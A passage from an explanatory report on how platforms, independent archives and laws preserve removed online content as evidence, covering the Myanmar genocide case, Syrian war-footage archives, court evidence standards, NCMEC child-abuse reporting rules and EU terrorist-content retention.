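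The ICJ also found that Myanmar had violated a 2020 order to preserve evidence. Facebook's copies were valuable partly because Myanmar could not destroy them.

### How kept copies let Facebook correct its mistakes

Facebook told the court that it routinely stores removed content in case a user successfully appeals. Its figures for January to March 2020, collected by Human Rights Watch, indicate how often it used those copies. The percentages below are calculated from those figures.

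| Type of content | Removed | Appealed (share of removals) | Restored on appeal (share of appeals) | Restored without appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrorist propaganda" | 6.3 million | 180,100 (2.9%) | 22,900 (12.7%) | 199,200 |
| Graphic violence | 25.5 million | 479,700 (1.9%) | 119,500 (24.9%) | 1,500 |
| Hate speech | 9.6 million | 1.3 million (13.5%) | 63,600 (4.9%) | 1,100 |
| "Organized hate" | 4.7 million | 232,900 (5.0%) | 57,300 (24.6%) | 11,300 |

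Facebook restored 222,100 items it had removed as terrorist propaganda, equal to about 3.5% of the number it removed. It restored 90% of them without an appeal. If Facebook had deleted the items immediately, it could not have restored any of them.

These figures are not enough to calculate the filter's error rate. If the 12.7% success rate among appeals held for all removals, about 800,000 of the 6.3 million would have been mistakes. But the people who appeal are not a random sample. Someone who posted real propaganda has little reason to appeal, which would make 12.7% too high. YouTube's removals showed that some people with a good case can't appeal and others lose, which would make it too low.

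The 3.5% figure is closer to a minimum, because it covers only mistakes that Facebook found and admitted. It is also approximate, because some of the restored items may have been removed in an earlier quarter, and a company can restore a post because it has changed a rule.

Only terrorist propaganda had a large number of restorations without an appeal. Restorations without an appeal made up 16% of all restorations for organized hate and less than 2% for graphic violence and hate speech. If Facebook had regularly rechecked everything it removed, the shares would probably have been more similar across categories. It more likely made one or a few large corrections, for example after a faulty match had removed thousands of copies of the same harmless file. Human Rights Watch does not report the cause.

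A company can make a correction on that scale without thousands of users noticing the same error, but it has to find the error itself, because outsiders can check only the posts they saw before removal. Activists at Human Rights Myanmar recently monitored more than 600 hate speech posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. Half of those on Facebook disappeared during the monitoring, so the activists could at least judge those removals.

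### How long Meta keeps removed content

In 2020, Facebook's policy was to preserve content for 90 days after a valid request while it waited for formal legal papers. That August, a representative told Human Rights Watch that data retention laws limited how long the company could hold removed content, and that law enforcement could request an extension. Human Rights Watch knew of content that Facebook had kept for much longer than 90 days. The clearest general figure Meta has given is the one-year period it described in 2023.

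Facebook kept the Myanmar content much longer. It began removing the content in August 2018 and still had it in December 2021. Under a strict one-year rule, the first batch would have been deleted by August 2019, about three months before The Gambia sued and ten months before it asked for the posts. The content survived because Facebook chose to keep it and because a UN body with a mandate for Myanmar asked it to, and most conflicts have no such body.

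### The Oversight Board's recommendations on preserving evidence

The Oversight Board first raised the preservation of evidence in its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, and returned to it in *Armenian prisoners of war video* (2023). In October 2022, a page whose stated purpose was to document Azerbaijani war crimes posted a video of wounded Armenian soldiers whom Azerbaijani troops had apparently just captured. Meta made an exception to its ban on identifying prisoners of war because the video was in the public interest. It left the video up behind a warning, and the board agreed with that decision.

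Fewer than 100 people had viewed the video on that page. Meta's security team found it there only because they had first seen the footage on Twitter. If Meta had removed the video under the ordinary rule, few people would have known the post existed.

The board asked Meta to write a protocol for preserving evidence of atrocities and, where appropriate, sharing it with courts and investigators. The protocol was to explain when preservation starts and ends, how long Meta keeps copies, and how investigators can request them, with safeguards for users' privacy. The board separately recommended that Meta publish the protocol. In *How Meta should approach preserving content depicting potential war crimes* (2023), TRIAL International, a group that works on prosecuting international crimes, had urged the board to support preservation. Meta must respond to the board's recommendations but does not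 have to follow them, whereas the board's rulings on individual posts are binding.

Meta answered in August 2023. It marked the first recommendation as "implementing in part" and said it was in the final stages of developing an approach, which would take account of requests from international courts and investigators. It offered the board a confidential briefing but promised only to look for opportunities to share information publicly, within security and legal limits.

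That December the board returned to the subject in its decisions on two videos from the war between Israel and Hamas, including the one from Al-Shifa Hospital. It urged Meta to preserve content that may contain evidence of human rights violations, as PBS reported.

By September 1, 2026, when the Oversight Board issued its decision on the two videos from Iran, Meta had given the briefing but published nothing. According to the board, one of the Iranian users, a self-described professional journalist, had accused Meta of "aiding in the erasure of history". Meta restored both videos after the board contacted it. The users had posted them in February, so a retention period of a few weeks might well have been too short even for an appeal.

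Meta has therefore carried out the part of the recommendations that outsiders cannot check. The board had said it would consider the first recommendation implemented when Meta shared its updated internal documents, a stricter test than a briefing.

### Meta's reasons for refusing outsiders

Meta's strongest reason for withholding removed content is legal. Since Boasberg's ruling, the company would break the Stored Communications Act if it gave a foreign government, a journalist or a researcher the private messages from a removed account, unless one of the Act's exceptions applied. In 2023 Meta also cited "myriad legal, regulatory, and privacy challenges" in sharing removed content more widely, but did not list them.

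Safety is another reason. In the Armenian case, Meta acknowledged that the families and friends of identified prisoners can face ostracism or violence. Meta was discussing a public post, but a leaked copy carries the same risk.

Myanmar itself illustrates Facebook's warning that governments could exploit a narrower reading of the Act. In 2017 the company was also deleting posts by Rohingya activists, according to The Conversation, and in February 2021 the army seized power in a coup. If closing an account ended the legal protection of its messages, the Act would not have stopped Facebook from giving an activist's messages to the army that the activist had accused of atrocities.

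Biddle (2026) reports in *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* that Israel asked Meta to remove posts about its war with Iran, including images of missile impacts, and that Meta sometimes complied. Meta responded that anyone can report content and that it assesses every report under its own policies. The reported requests were for removal, not users' data, but a government that wants such posts gone might also want to know who made them.

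Critics generally accept that private messages need protection, but they complain that companies use the law to refuse too much. Human Rights Watch reports that platforms told some groups requesting removed content that sharing it with anyone would be illegal. As of 2020, the organization knew of no case in which a company had given independent groups or journalists access to removed content without also putting it back online.

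The Gambia's case supports the critics on public posts. Anyone on Facebook could read these posts before the company removed them, and it eventually agreed to produce them with their metadata. The Act is therefore a poor explanation for withholding similar posts from a vetted researcher, although metadata that could identify an activist needs more care.

The UN mechanism's work is evidence that a trusted recipient can handle such material. It shares only selected items, after checking that this endangers nobody and that whoever supplied the information consents, and it redacts identities where necessary. But Meta describes its disclosures to the mechanism as voluntary, so it could refuse the next investigator who asks. Some critics therefore want someone other than the platform to hold the copies. Faruqui also wrote that the Act badly needed an update, and the law professor Orin Kerr said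 Faruqui's ruling highlighted the need for Congress and higher courts to provide one, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge to Facebook*.

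## Independent archives for evidence of atrocities

Several organisations keep copies of war footage without the platforms' help by downloading it while it is still public. Airwars built a system for this when posts linked to the Islamic State began to disappear within minutes. According to Human Rights Watch, the US-led coalition asked Airwars for a deleted Islamic State video that showed what a coalition strike had done to civilians. Investigators without copies have had trouble backing up their findings. Bellingcat used online photos and videos to link a Russian army missile launcher to the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, but when lawyers asked for that work, much of the material was gone, and Bellingcat spent a long time looking for other copies. For its investigations in Yemen, Bellingcat relied on a specialist, the Yemeni Archive, to preserve the material.

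The Yemeni Archive belongs to Mnemonic, a German nonprofit that grew out of the Syrian Archive. According to LawPod's *Nataliia Gladkova On The Ukrainian Archive*, Mnemonic also runs a Ukrainian Archive with over 7.6 million digital records, and that archive's former manager coordinated confidential investigations for war crimes units.

### One hospital attack, from upload to legal filing

On May 5, 2019, air strikes hit Kafr Nabl Surgical Hospital in Idlib, Syria. The attack killed two brothers and endangered about 30 people working in or using the hospital. Syrian journalists uploaded footage of the smoke that day, and one video appears to show an explosion on the building itself. McAvoy and Murray (2024) describe in *Russia’s Attack on Kafr Nabl Surgical Hospital* how such footage became evidence in a case against Russia. Both worked on the case, and McAvoy is a legal adviser at Mnemonic.

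The Syrian Archive looks for videos mainly by following sources it already trusts. By 2024 it had 5,024 sources, including reporters, news agencies, field clinics and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service. It says its researchers consider how long a source has been reporting, whether its uploads consistently come from one place, and whether it posts its own footage or other people's. The archive is more likely to miss a video from someone who films a single air strike and posts it from a new account.

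The archive's software, Diwan, downloads the video and its web page and takes a screenshot before anyone checks whether the video is genuine, because the post could disappear during the check. The software computes two hashes of the file by different methods, and an outside service timestamps it. The timestamp addresses the suspicion that the archive itself altered the video and then computed new hashes, which hashes alone cannot do. The archive stores backup copies on servers around the world.

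Next, the archive adds metadata. Software extracts some of it and flags objects such as cluster munitions, while researchers note landmarks, weather, dialects, uniforms and weapons. To verify a video, they then establish who uploaded it and where and when it was filmed. They compare buildings, minarets and mountain ridges with satellite images, and the upload date with news and human rights reports about the same attack. They can usually identify the uploader but not the person who filmed the video.

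By 2024 the archive had preserved 3,578,591 videos, processed 650,000 and verified 8,249, or about one in 430 of those preserved. The rest stay unverified until an investigator has a reason to look at them. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but it means that a video's presence in the archive is not evidence that it is genuine.

In late summer 2019, a few months after the Kafr Nabl hospital was attacked, investigators met in Berlin to choose a hospital attack that was clearly illegal and that Russia had clearly carried out. They looked for hospitals with no fighters nearby, so that Russia could not easily claim a military target. Soon afterwards, The New York Times published intercepted conversations between Russian pilots and ground control that tied several hospital attacks to Russia, including the one on Kafr Nabl. A team at the University of Essex then used the preserved footage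 to work out where and when people had filmed the strikes. The investigators did not have to contact survivors until they knew that a case was feasible, which spared survivors from reliving the attack for a case that might never be filed.

The Syrian Archive later wrote a report from 102 relevant items, working separately from the rest of the case team. It traced four smoke plumes to the hospital and its immediate surroundings, and concluded that at least four strikes had hit or affected the building. Repeated strikes on one day suggest deliberate targeting, but the report did not treat them as proof. Other experts, using unpublished images, found craters inside the areas the archive had marked as the likely sources of the smoke. Witnesses also described treating a victim at a spot where the footage shows possible bloodstains.

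Survivors filed the case with the UN Human Rights Committee on May 1, 2024, almost five years after the attack. They were still waiting for a decision that December.

Mnemonic also brings cases itself. It used archived material about the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in a criminal complaint to prosecutors in Germany, France and Sweden, according to The New Institute's *An archive of atrocities*. A defence lawyer could fairly ask whether an organisation that seeks prosecutions selects evidence neutrally. Keeping the Kafr Nabl report separate from the rest of the case partly addressed this concern.

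### What courts require

International courts have few specific rules about digital evidence. Judges weigh an item's relevance and how much it can prove against any unfair prejudice to the trial, according to *Closing cases with open-source* (White, 2023). They usually admit relevant material and decide at the end how much weight it deserves. But in the trial of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, ICC judges refused to admit a video because the prosecution couldn't say when it was filmed, according to *Lessons from and for Syria* (Bienfait, 2025).

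A video counts as authentic only if it is what the side presenting it says it is and nobody has tampered with it. Clues inside the file, such as a recognisable street, can support this, as can the chain of custody. White describes two ways to prove an unbroken chain. Everyone who held the file can testify about what they did with it, or an expert can show that its hash in court matches the hash from the day of collection. The safest practice is to leave the original file untouched and work only on a copy. Storing files with an outside cloud company makes the chain harder to prove, because people outside the archive's control may be able to open them.

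An outside archive's chain of custody starts when the archive downloads the video, perhaps hours or years after someone filmed it, and a hash can't show what happened in between. Investigators have to fill that gap with landmarks, witnesses and other recordings, or with the platform's own upload records. Platforms generally don't offer downloads, so archives have to use outside software. As of 2023, no international court had ruled on whether that weakens the chain of custody.

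National courts can be more demanding. Dutch prosecutors must supply a statement signed by a police officer explaining how the evidence was collected and preserved. In a Swedish case, the national forensic centre examined images from Facebook and concluded that nobody had manipulated them. Defence lawyers increasingly contest such material. At the ICC, the defence in the case against Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona and Alfred Yekatom suggested that evidence from Facebook was "fake news".

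The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations is the main guide for investigators. The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, planned to launch it on December 1, 2020, according to Al Majalla's *Big Tech Can Help Bring War Criminals to Justice*, a reprint from Foreign Affairs. It sets minimum standards for collecting, analysing and preserving public online information. Its principles are professional, methodological and ethical, according to the Lieber Institute's *Strengthening Atrocity Cases with Digital Open Source Investigations*. Following the protocol makes evidence easier to defend, but it does not bind judges, so a court may still refuse to admit the evidence.

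Its recommendation that investigators obtain consent from the people who created the content is hard to follow at scale. An archive that saves millions of videos before checking them can't ask everyone first, and many uploaders are anonymous, often for their own safety. Consent is more realistic later, when a lawyer wants to use a particular video.

### What synthetic video changes

After the Assad government fell in December 2024, people shared an AI-generated video that supposedly showed underground cells in Saydnaya prison. Bienfait warns that prosecutors may hesitate to use footage without metadata or other verification, because a fake could undermine their whole case.

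Video generators have made old copies with reliable dates more valuable. If an outside service timestamped a video in May 2019, nobody can have made that file with a generator released five years later. A copy first saved in 2026 offers no such assurance, even if it is genuine. But the timestamp proves only that the file existed by that date. The scene could still have been staged, the caption written falsely, or the footage edited with the tools of the time.

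For new footage, an early copy is much weaker evidence of authenticity, because an archive can save and timestamp a synthetic video within minutes of a forger uploading it. A fake video can therefore have a perfect chain of custody from the moment the archive saves it.

One remedy is to start the chain of custody when the footage is recorded. The International Bar Association's eyeWitness to Atrocities app records the date, time and location with the footage and sends a master copy to a secure server. Bienfait, who works for eyeWitness, recommends it for Syria, but White points out that most people will use the apps they already know. For ordinary uploads, the better protection is agreement between independent sources. Anyone faking the Kafr Nabl attack would have had to make the videos, the craters, the pilots' conversations and the witnesses' accounts all consistent.

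### What outside archives cannot save

An independent archive can't download a video that a filter blocked at upload, so it collects less as filters get faster, no matter how good its list of sources is. It also can't download some public posts because platforms block automated downloading tools, according to Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives*.

Outside archives also lack most of the platform's account data, such as the records that helped to tie the Myanmar pages to the army.

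### Proposals for an archive supplied by the platforms

In 2020, Human Rights Watch called for an independent body that would receive removed material directly from the platforms. It would take posts that companies had classified as terrorist or violent extremist, other posts that could be evidence of serious international crimes, and content from fake networks like the Myanmar army's. The proposal drew on the US clearing house for child abuse reports, but the new body would have no statutory tie to any government. Investigators, journalists, academics and human rights groups would have access to the material.

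Human Rights Watch left much of the design to a consultation, including how specific a request would have to be. Investigators can't name a video that nobody outside the platform has seen, so they would need to search by place and date. That would expose far more unrelated people to each search. A file blocked at upload raises a further privacy question, because its owner meant to publish it but it never became public.

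*Digital Lockers*, a report by Berkeley's Human Rights Center, sets out five archive models with the strengths and weaknesses of each. According to Al Majalla, archives of other criminal evidence, such as terrorist material and records of antiquities trafficking, vary in who holds the content, who submits it, whether the law compels companies to preserve it and who can see it. The table compares existing outside archives with three proposed arrangements for atrocity evidence.

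| Holder | Source of the material | Legal basis | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside archive, such as Mnemonic | Its own downloads and direct submissions | No power to compel platforms | Needs no agreement from platforms | Misses files blocked at upload and most account data |
| The platform | Its own removals | Company policy, unless a law requires it | Has the file, metadata and account data together | The company controls access |
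| Independent nonprofit, as Human Rights Watch proposes | Transfers from platforms | Would need legal authority to keep the material | Could serve more than police and prosecutors | Depends on platforms being willing and legally able to share |
| Standing international investigative body, as White proposes | Its own collection and agreements with platforms | An international mandate | Common standards suited to trials | Could not force platforms to share; would probably rely on voluntary funding |

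In *Social media companies are facing pressure to start archiving war crimes evidence*, Alexa Koenig, then the Human Rights Center's executive director, tells Thompson that some ICC judges would prefer to receive material directly from the company, with its metadata intact. An intermediary adds a link to the chain of custody, but this is a small drawback if both sides record the file's hash at the handover. An independent holder could answer requests under published rules, which is a more important difference.

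The law is a bigger obstacle than choosing who should hold the archive. Human Rights Watch asked Twitter for access to the missing posts cited in its own reports. Twitter replied that the Stored Communications Act prevented it from providing copies, but said it supported efforts to find legal ways to widen access. Koenig also mentions copyright and national security. An independent archive that wanted American companies' non-public material would probably need a change in US law.

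White's standing body would avoid the cost of setting up a new UN investigation for each conflict, and could negotiate one agreement with each platform. Defence lawyers could also use its collection, which would make trials fairer because a prosecutor with a large budget can otherwise search far more footage than the defence can.

### Who decides what to keep

Deutch and Habal (2018) examine the archive's method in *The Syrian Archive* and argue that tagging, indexing and defining categories of data are political acts. Listing trusted sources is political in the same sense, since it affects whose footage survives.

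Al Majalla acknowledges that "war crime" is hard to define in a way software can detect, and suggests starting with clear cases such as mass killings or chemical weapons. That would make the archive smaller and easier to defend, but it would leave out crimes that don't look like crimes at first. The coalition's video of the strike on Bassim Razzo's home had a caption about a car-bomb factory, so a search for attacks on civilians would probably have missed it.

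Koenig suggested to Thompson setting a date range and an area, and keeping whatever the platforms' filters had removed there for longer. The software would have less to do, and investigators would make the legal judgments. But someone would still have to choose which wars to cover, and a body that follows the interests of its Western funders could neglect other people's wars. The archive would also fill with posts unrelated to crimes. In Ukraine, over-collection has led to security threats and coordination problems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ukraine may mark a turning point in documenting war crimes*.

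### Who pays

White found that some investigative groups cannot afford to store anything and rely on material staying online. Mnemonic can afford to store material, but at least some of its funding comes from short grants. Mnemonic's *Analyse and tag archived content on mis/disinformation, hate speech* (2026) and five related budget entries list about £128,000 from the British Foreign Office for work on Syria between November 2025 and June 2026. About £29,000 of that was for maintaining and improving servers and software, and £19,000 for monitoring and archiving. The largest item, almost £33,000, was for analysing and tagging disinformation and hate speech. So a funder's priorities can affect which parts of a collection become searchable, even if the funder never asks for anything to be removed.

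An eight-month grant is too short to preserve evidence that a court may need in ten years. Government funding can also stop suddenly. According to Newswav's *US foreign aid cuts harm human rights globally*, the United States had been the largest donor to human rights work for decades before it cut foreign aid in early 2025, and the cuts made abuses harder to document. Koenig has proposed a permanent endowment, initially funded by the social media companies and some large governments. That would protect the archive from annual budget cuts, though the initial donors might still want a say in its rules.

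### Protecting the people filmed and the archive itself

For years, campaigners wanted one large collection that everyone could use. Koenig says that lawyers hated the idea because some of the material "could really get people killed". Hiding an uploader's name may not be enough to protect them, because White notes that a determined person can identify them from the date, time and other details. By 2022 the discussion had moved towards separate archives: a public one for history, a secure one for legal evidence and another for social scientists.

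Archives need their own access rules because court rules may do little to enforce privacy. The ICC can exclude evidence obtained by violating human rights if the violation makes the evidence unreliable or if admitting it would seriously damage the proceedings. White argues that a privacy violation would probably not lead to exclusion, because the video would show the same thing whether or not privacy was violated.

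Archives also have to weigh privacy against the public's interest in knowing what happened. In 2005 Guatemala decided to open its national police archive, nearly five miles of records with the names and photographs of people the police had arrested. Kate Doyle of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, told Human Rights Watch that privacy rights in such archives must be taken seriously but are "not absolute". The case for disclosure is much weaker for footage of a current war, because the people who could punish a witness may still be in power.

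Governments and hackers can also target an archive. Backups in several countries make it harder for one state to destroy everything, but they also put a server within reach of more states. Some organisations keep their files on machines disconnected from the internet, which protects against hackers but makes sharing harder. A state may also be able to disrupt an archive without seizing its files. YouTube removed three Palestinian groups' channels because of US sanctions, and an archive that depends on American hosting companies could lose its service in the same way.

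An archive held by the United Nations can also face an uncertain future. UNITAD, a UN team that investigated Islamic State crimes in Iraq, built a large digital archive. According to LawPod's *Building Digital Archives at the UN*, that archive is now in New York, and no one has a clear mandate to use it.

### What had been adopted by late 2026

No major platform appears to have begun routinely sending removed material to an independent archive by late 2026. In May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, four members of the US Congress wrote to the heads of YouTube, TikTok, Twitter and Meta with a less ambitious request, for a digital archive of war crimes evidence. Koenig said at the time that the companies had become more willing to listen but had no legal obligation to collect such evidence. Meta's approach to preserving it, still unpublished in September 2026, leaves the decision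 to the company.

In March 2022, the University of Oxford, the International Bar Association and Berkeley's Human Rights Center began a joint project on how technology companies and lawyers could preserve this material. It aimed partly to find out whether an international investigator could gain the power to compel companies to hand over content directly. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Mass Atrocities in the Digital Age* describes a planned final report with guidance and recommendations. In late November 2026, the project's page still described the work as ongoing and listed no published report.

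## Child sexual abuse images, where law requires both removal and preservation

Human Rights Watch modelled its proposed war-crimes archive on an existing US system for child sexual abuse images. Technology companies report the images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit, which passes the reports to the police.

Child sexual abuse images have the strongest case for destruction of any flagged material, because possessing them is a crime and each new copy harms the child again. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to the center. Yet American law requires a company that reports such an image to keep a copy for a year.

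### From detection to destruction

Most of the procedure is in section 2258A of Title 18, the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022).

1. Detection. A company can compare the hash of each file with a list of known abuse images, or run a classifier that flags images nobody has catalogued. The law does not require it to search. Its duty begins once it has "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence.
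2. Removal. The company takes the image out of public view. Section 2258A does not mention this step, but a company that knowingly left the image up could face prosecution itself.
3. Report. The company must tell NCMEC's CyberTipline what it found "as soon as reasonably possible".
4. Preservation. Once the company submits the report, it has to keep the contents, along with any reasonably accessible files that may give context. It must store them securely and limit which employees can open them.
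5. Referral. NCMEC reviews the report, tries to work out where the offence happened and makes the report available to the police. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States.
6. Destruction. If the police ask, the company and NCMEC must permanently destroy the images. Otherwise the company's duty to keep them ends after a year, but section 2258A sets no date by which it has to delete them.

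Under the general American rule, published by GovInfo, a company has to preserve electronic records when a government body asks, which helps only investigators who know the material exists. With abuse images, unusually, the company's own report counts as the request, so the company has to preserve the evidence before the police know about the case.

### Why Congress lengthened the period to a year

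The preservation period was 90 days until May 2024, when the U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, extended it to a year. Representative Laurel Lee, who sponsored the House version, said this would give police "much-needed time to conduct comprehensive investigations", according to the Congressional Record's *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* (2024). The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *New Minor Safety Obligations for Online Services* (2024) says a year is a more realistic time for police to request and obtain data.

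Ninety days was short because every report has to go through several steps. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, or about 58,000 a day. Its staff and software have to sort them, the right police force has to take up each case, and officers may then need a warrant for the rest of the account. If this took four months, the company could already have deleted the evidence.

According to *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024), the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, had recommended keeping the material for at least 180 days. Riana Pfefferkorn helped develop that recommendation. Congress doubled the figure and let companies keep the material longer if they do so to combat child exploitation. It also raised the maximum fine for knowingly and wilfully failing to report, from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first offence by one of the largest companies.

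### Who may lawfully hold the images

Mnemonic can download a war video and keep it for years, but a group that did the same with abuse images would be committing a crime, even with good intentions. NCMEC can hold them because the U.S. Code (2022) bars civil claims and criminal charges over its CyberTipline work, except in cases of misconduct. Human Rights Watch describes this as a right to possess the material indefinitely, although NCMEC must destroy images when police tell it to. Companies have similar protection for reporting and preserving the images.

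Protection from liability has to cover everyone who handles the files. Before the REPORT Act, cloud companies were unwilling to provide services to NCMEC because they feared liability. The Act protects the storage contractors that NCMEC designates. It requires them to encrypt the images, let as few employees as possible see them, and undergo an independent security audit every year. The Act also protects people who send in images of their own abuse as children.

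Companies also need permission to hand over private messages. The Stored Communications Act, which prevented The Gambia from obtaining the Myanmar officials' messages, has an exception for reports to NCMEC but none for a war-crimes archive.

Most companies only need to recognise the images, and they can do so with hashes, without holding a collection. NCMEC is allowed to give companies hashes but not the images. Its analysts review each file at least three times before adding the hash to the list, and by the end of 2025 it was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Hashes also spare NCMEC's staff from viewing the same abuse repeatedly, as only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique.

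Outsiders cannot tell what content a hash represents in the industry's database of "terrorist" material. They can't inspect NCMEC's images either, but an organisation independent of the platforms has at least seen each file. A company that finds a match also has the matching file and can check it before reporting.

### The exception to zero data retention

The reporting duty also limits the strictest deletion promises that AI companies make. Under zero data retention, an AI company does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI offers this to approved business customers, but it still scans the images and files they submit. If its classifier flags an image as potential abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review.

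OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states this exception in a footnote and gives the legal duty to report as the reason. That duty is only part of the reason, because the law does not require OpenAI to scan anything. Once it does scan, however, it can hardly delete a flagged image immediately, because it could then neither check the flag nor give NCMEC the evidence.

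Manual review also gives the customer some protection, since a person can reject a false positive before a report goes out. But a harmless image can still stay on OpenAI's servers even though the customer was promised that nothing would be kept, and the rule sets no time limit for the review.

### Family photographs and other mistakes

A hash list covers images that people have already reviewed, so it should rarely flag a new family photograph. A classifier is more likely to flag one because it is designed to judge unfamiliar images. If a parent photographs a child's rash to send to a doctor, the classifier's only input is a picture of a naked child.

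If the company then closes the account, the parent could lose years of e-mail and photographs, and might have to explain the picture to the police. Section 2258A does not require the company to close the account, but it gives the parent no right to notice or an appeal. Even if the police find no crime, the company decides whether to restore the account.

The preservation duty has no exception for mistaken reports either. The company has to keep the photograph for a year unless the police ask it to destroy it, and section 2258A gives the parent no equivalent right. The copy may help to clear the parent, because anyone who looks at it can see the mistake, but keeping it after that does not help the family.

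Hash matching can also produce many false matches. Perceptual hashes can match an image even after small changes, so a company has to decide how similar two files must be to count as a match. In 2025 Amazon reported 1,098,047 possible abuse images that it had found while scanning public web data for AI training. After people reviewed them, Amazon (2026) concluded that only 4,376, or about one in 250, were abuse images.

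Amazon set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything. The law gives companies some reason to do this, because they face large fines for knowingly failing to report and have broad legal protection when they report too much.

### Reports that police cannot use

Section 2258A requires a company to report, but leaves most of the report's contents to the company's "sole discretion". The company may include or omit the user's e-mail address, IP address and location, and the image itself. More than 10% of the reports that companies sent in 2025 had too little information for NCMEC to determine where the offence happened. Roughly half of these came from Amazon.

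In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies that together had sent 81% of the year's reports. The table covers five of them. Its figures come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), and the changes come from the committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

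| Company | Reports in 2025 | Problem | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 3.6 million | Routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation | Far fewer irrelevant reports |
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | No report gave a location or suspect | People review detections before reporting; Amazon retracted false positives |
| Snapchat | 752,000 | Police could not act on over 80% of the reports they gave feedback on | More chat history and notes |
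| X.AI | 135,000 | Over 90% originally unusable because they had little user information | Resubmitted with user and location details |
| Grindr | 111,000 | Only 4% gave any location | Resubmitted about 7,000 and promised about 54,000 more |

X.AI and Grindr could repair old reports because they still had the account data missing from them. But Amazon's representative told NCMEC that the company had deliberately built its systems to keep no record of what they flagged or whose it was. A duty to preserve a report's contents achieves little if the report contains almost nothing.

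Meta (2026), which submits the most reports, said it was disappointed by how NCMEC described them. By August 2026, NCMEC said all eight companies had significantly improved.

Better reports could help police decide which cases to investigate first. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a Stanford paper co-written by Pfefferkorn, found that two reports can look nearly identical to an officer, even though investigating one would lead nowhere and the other would uncover a child being abused.

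### Why outsiders can hardly study the system

To measure how often companies wrongly flag images, a researcher would need to see a sample of the flagged images. NCMEC can't provide one, because section 2258A lets it disclose reports only to the police, to companies for detection and in response to legal process. The police can share material with prosecutors and with a defendant facing charges over it, and a court can order other disclosures. Neither list includes researchers, and one who collected a separate test set would risk prosecution.

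The Stanford team instead interviewed 66 people, including police officers, NCMEC staff, company employees and defence lawyers. Interviews can show where reports are delayed, but not how many flags are wrong.

Outsiders have even misunderstood the published totals. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and its headline described a flood of AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* recounts that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. The misunderstanding lasted six months, until Bloomberg investigated. NCMEC could not have corrected it by checking the material, because the reports contained neither the files nor their hashes. NCMEC learned about the false positives only in January 2026.

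Some useful research would not require access to any images. Pfefferkorn wants the police to work with outside researchers to find out how many reports the police investigate and how many lead to prosecution. If the researchers also recorded how long each step takes, they could judge whether a year of preservation is enough.

### What could work for war footage and chat logs

Abuse images are illegal for almost everyone to possess, whatever the reason, so once NCMEC's analysts have classified a file, companies can apply that judgment to every copy. This doesn't work for war footage, because whether a video breaks the rules can depend on who posted it, so a hash match can't determine whether a copy should come down. A match could still be a good reason to preserve the copy, since a court might need the video whoever posted it.

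Automatic preservation would be the most useful feature to adopt for war footage. If platforms had to keep the file and its account data whenever they removed a video that may show a war crime, investigators would not have to know about the video in time to request it. A one-year preservation period would often be too short, as it would have been in the Sakhanh case. The duty would also have to be limited to a narrow set of removals, or platforms would have to store millions of unrelated posts.

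Automatically referring war footage to the police would be dangerous, because the police may work for the government whose crimes the video shows, and the report would tell them who uploaded it. A war-crimes archive would also need to give access to human rights groups and journalists, who do much of the investigating.

Chat logs are even less suited to hash matching, because people rarely have exactly the same conversation twice. Whether a message is dangerous can also depend on who sent it and what came before. CyberTipline staff have some experience with this problem, because the REPORT Act requires companies to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking as well as abuse images. Reports of enticement rose 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million.

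NCMEC found "consistency and quality issues" with nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on enticement and trafficking, and police could not pursue many of them. Snapchat often left out important details when it reported chats, but has since begun to include more of the chat history. The longer history gives police the context they need to recognise an offence, but also gives them more of the private conversations of people a company reported by mistake.

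## European rules on preserving removed content and opening it to researchers

The European Union requires platforms to keep removed terrorist content for six months. A similar American rule requires companies to keep child abuse images for a year after reporting them. EU law also lets vetted researchers apply for data that platforms hold internally, which may include removed posts. Applications opened in October 2025, and by mid-September 2026 regulators had not approved any.

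### Six months for terrorist content

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), an authority in any member state can order a company that hosts users' content to remove terrorist material throughout the EU within an hour of receiving the order. If the authority has never sent that company an order, it normally has to explain the procedure at least 12 hours in advance. The regulation covers material that users make public, but not e-mail or private messages.

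The deadline is short because footage of an attack can spread while the attack is still happening. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights cites the 2019 Christchurch attack, which was streamed worldwide on social media and has inspired many other attackers.

Article 6 of the regulation requires the company to keep the removed content for six months, along with related data that would otherwise be lost with it. That data can include the uploader's identity, login times and IP address, the kind of information that linked the Myanmar pages to the army.

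The copy may be used only to decide complaints and court challenges, so that the company can restore content it should not have removed, or to prevent, investigate and prosecute terrorist offences. An authority or court can extend the six months only for the first purpose, while a challenge is pending. The police therefore have to find what they need within six months and secure it under ordinary criminal procedure. In the Sakhanh case, Swedish investigators began work about four years after the killings.

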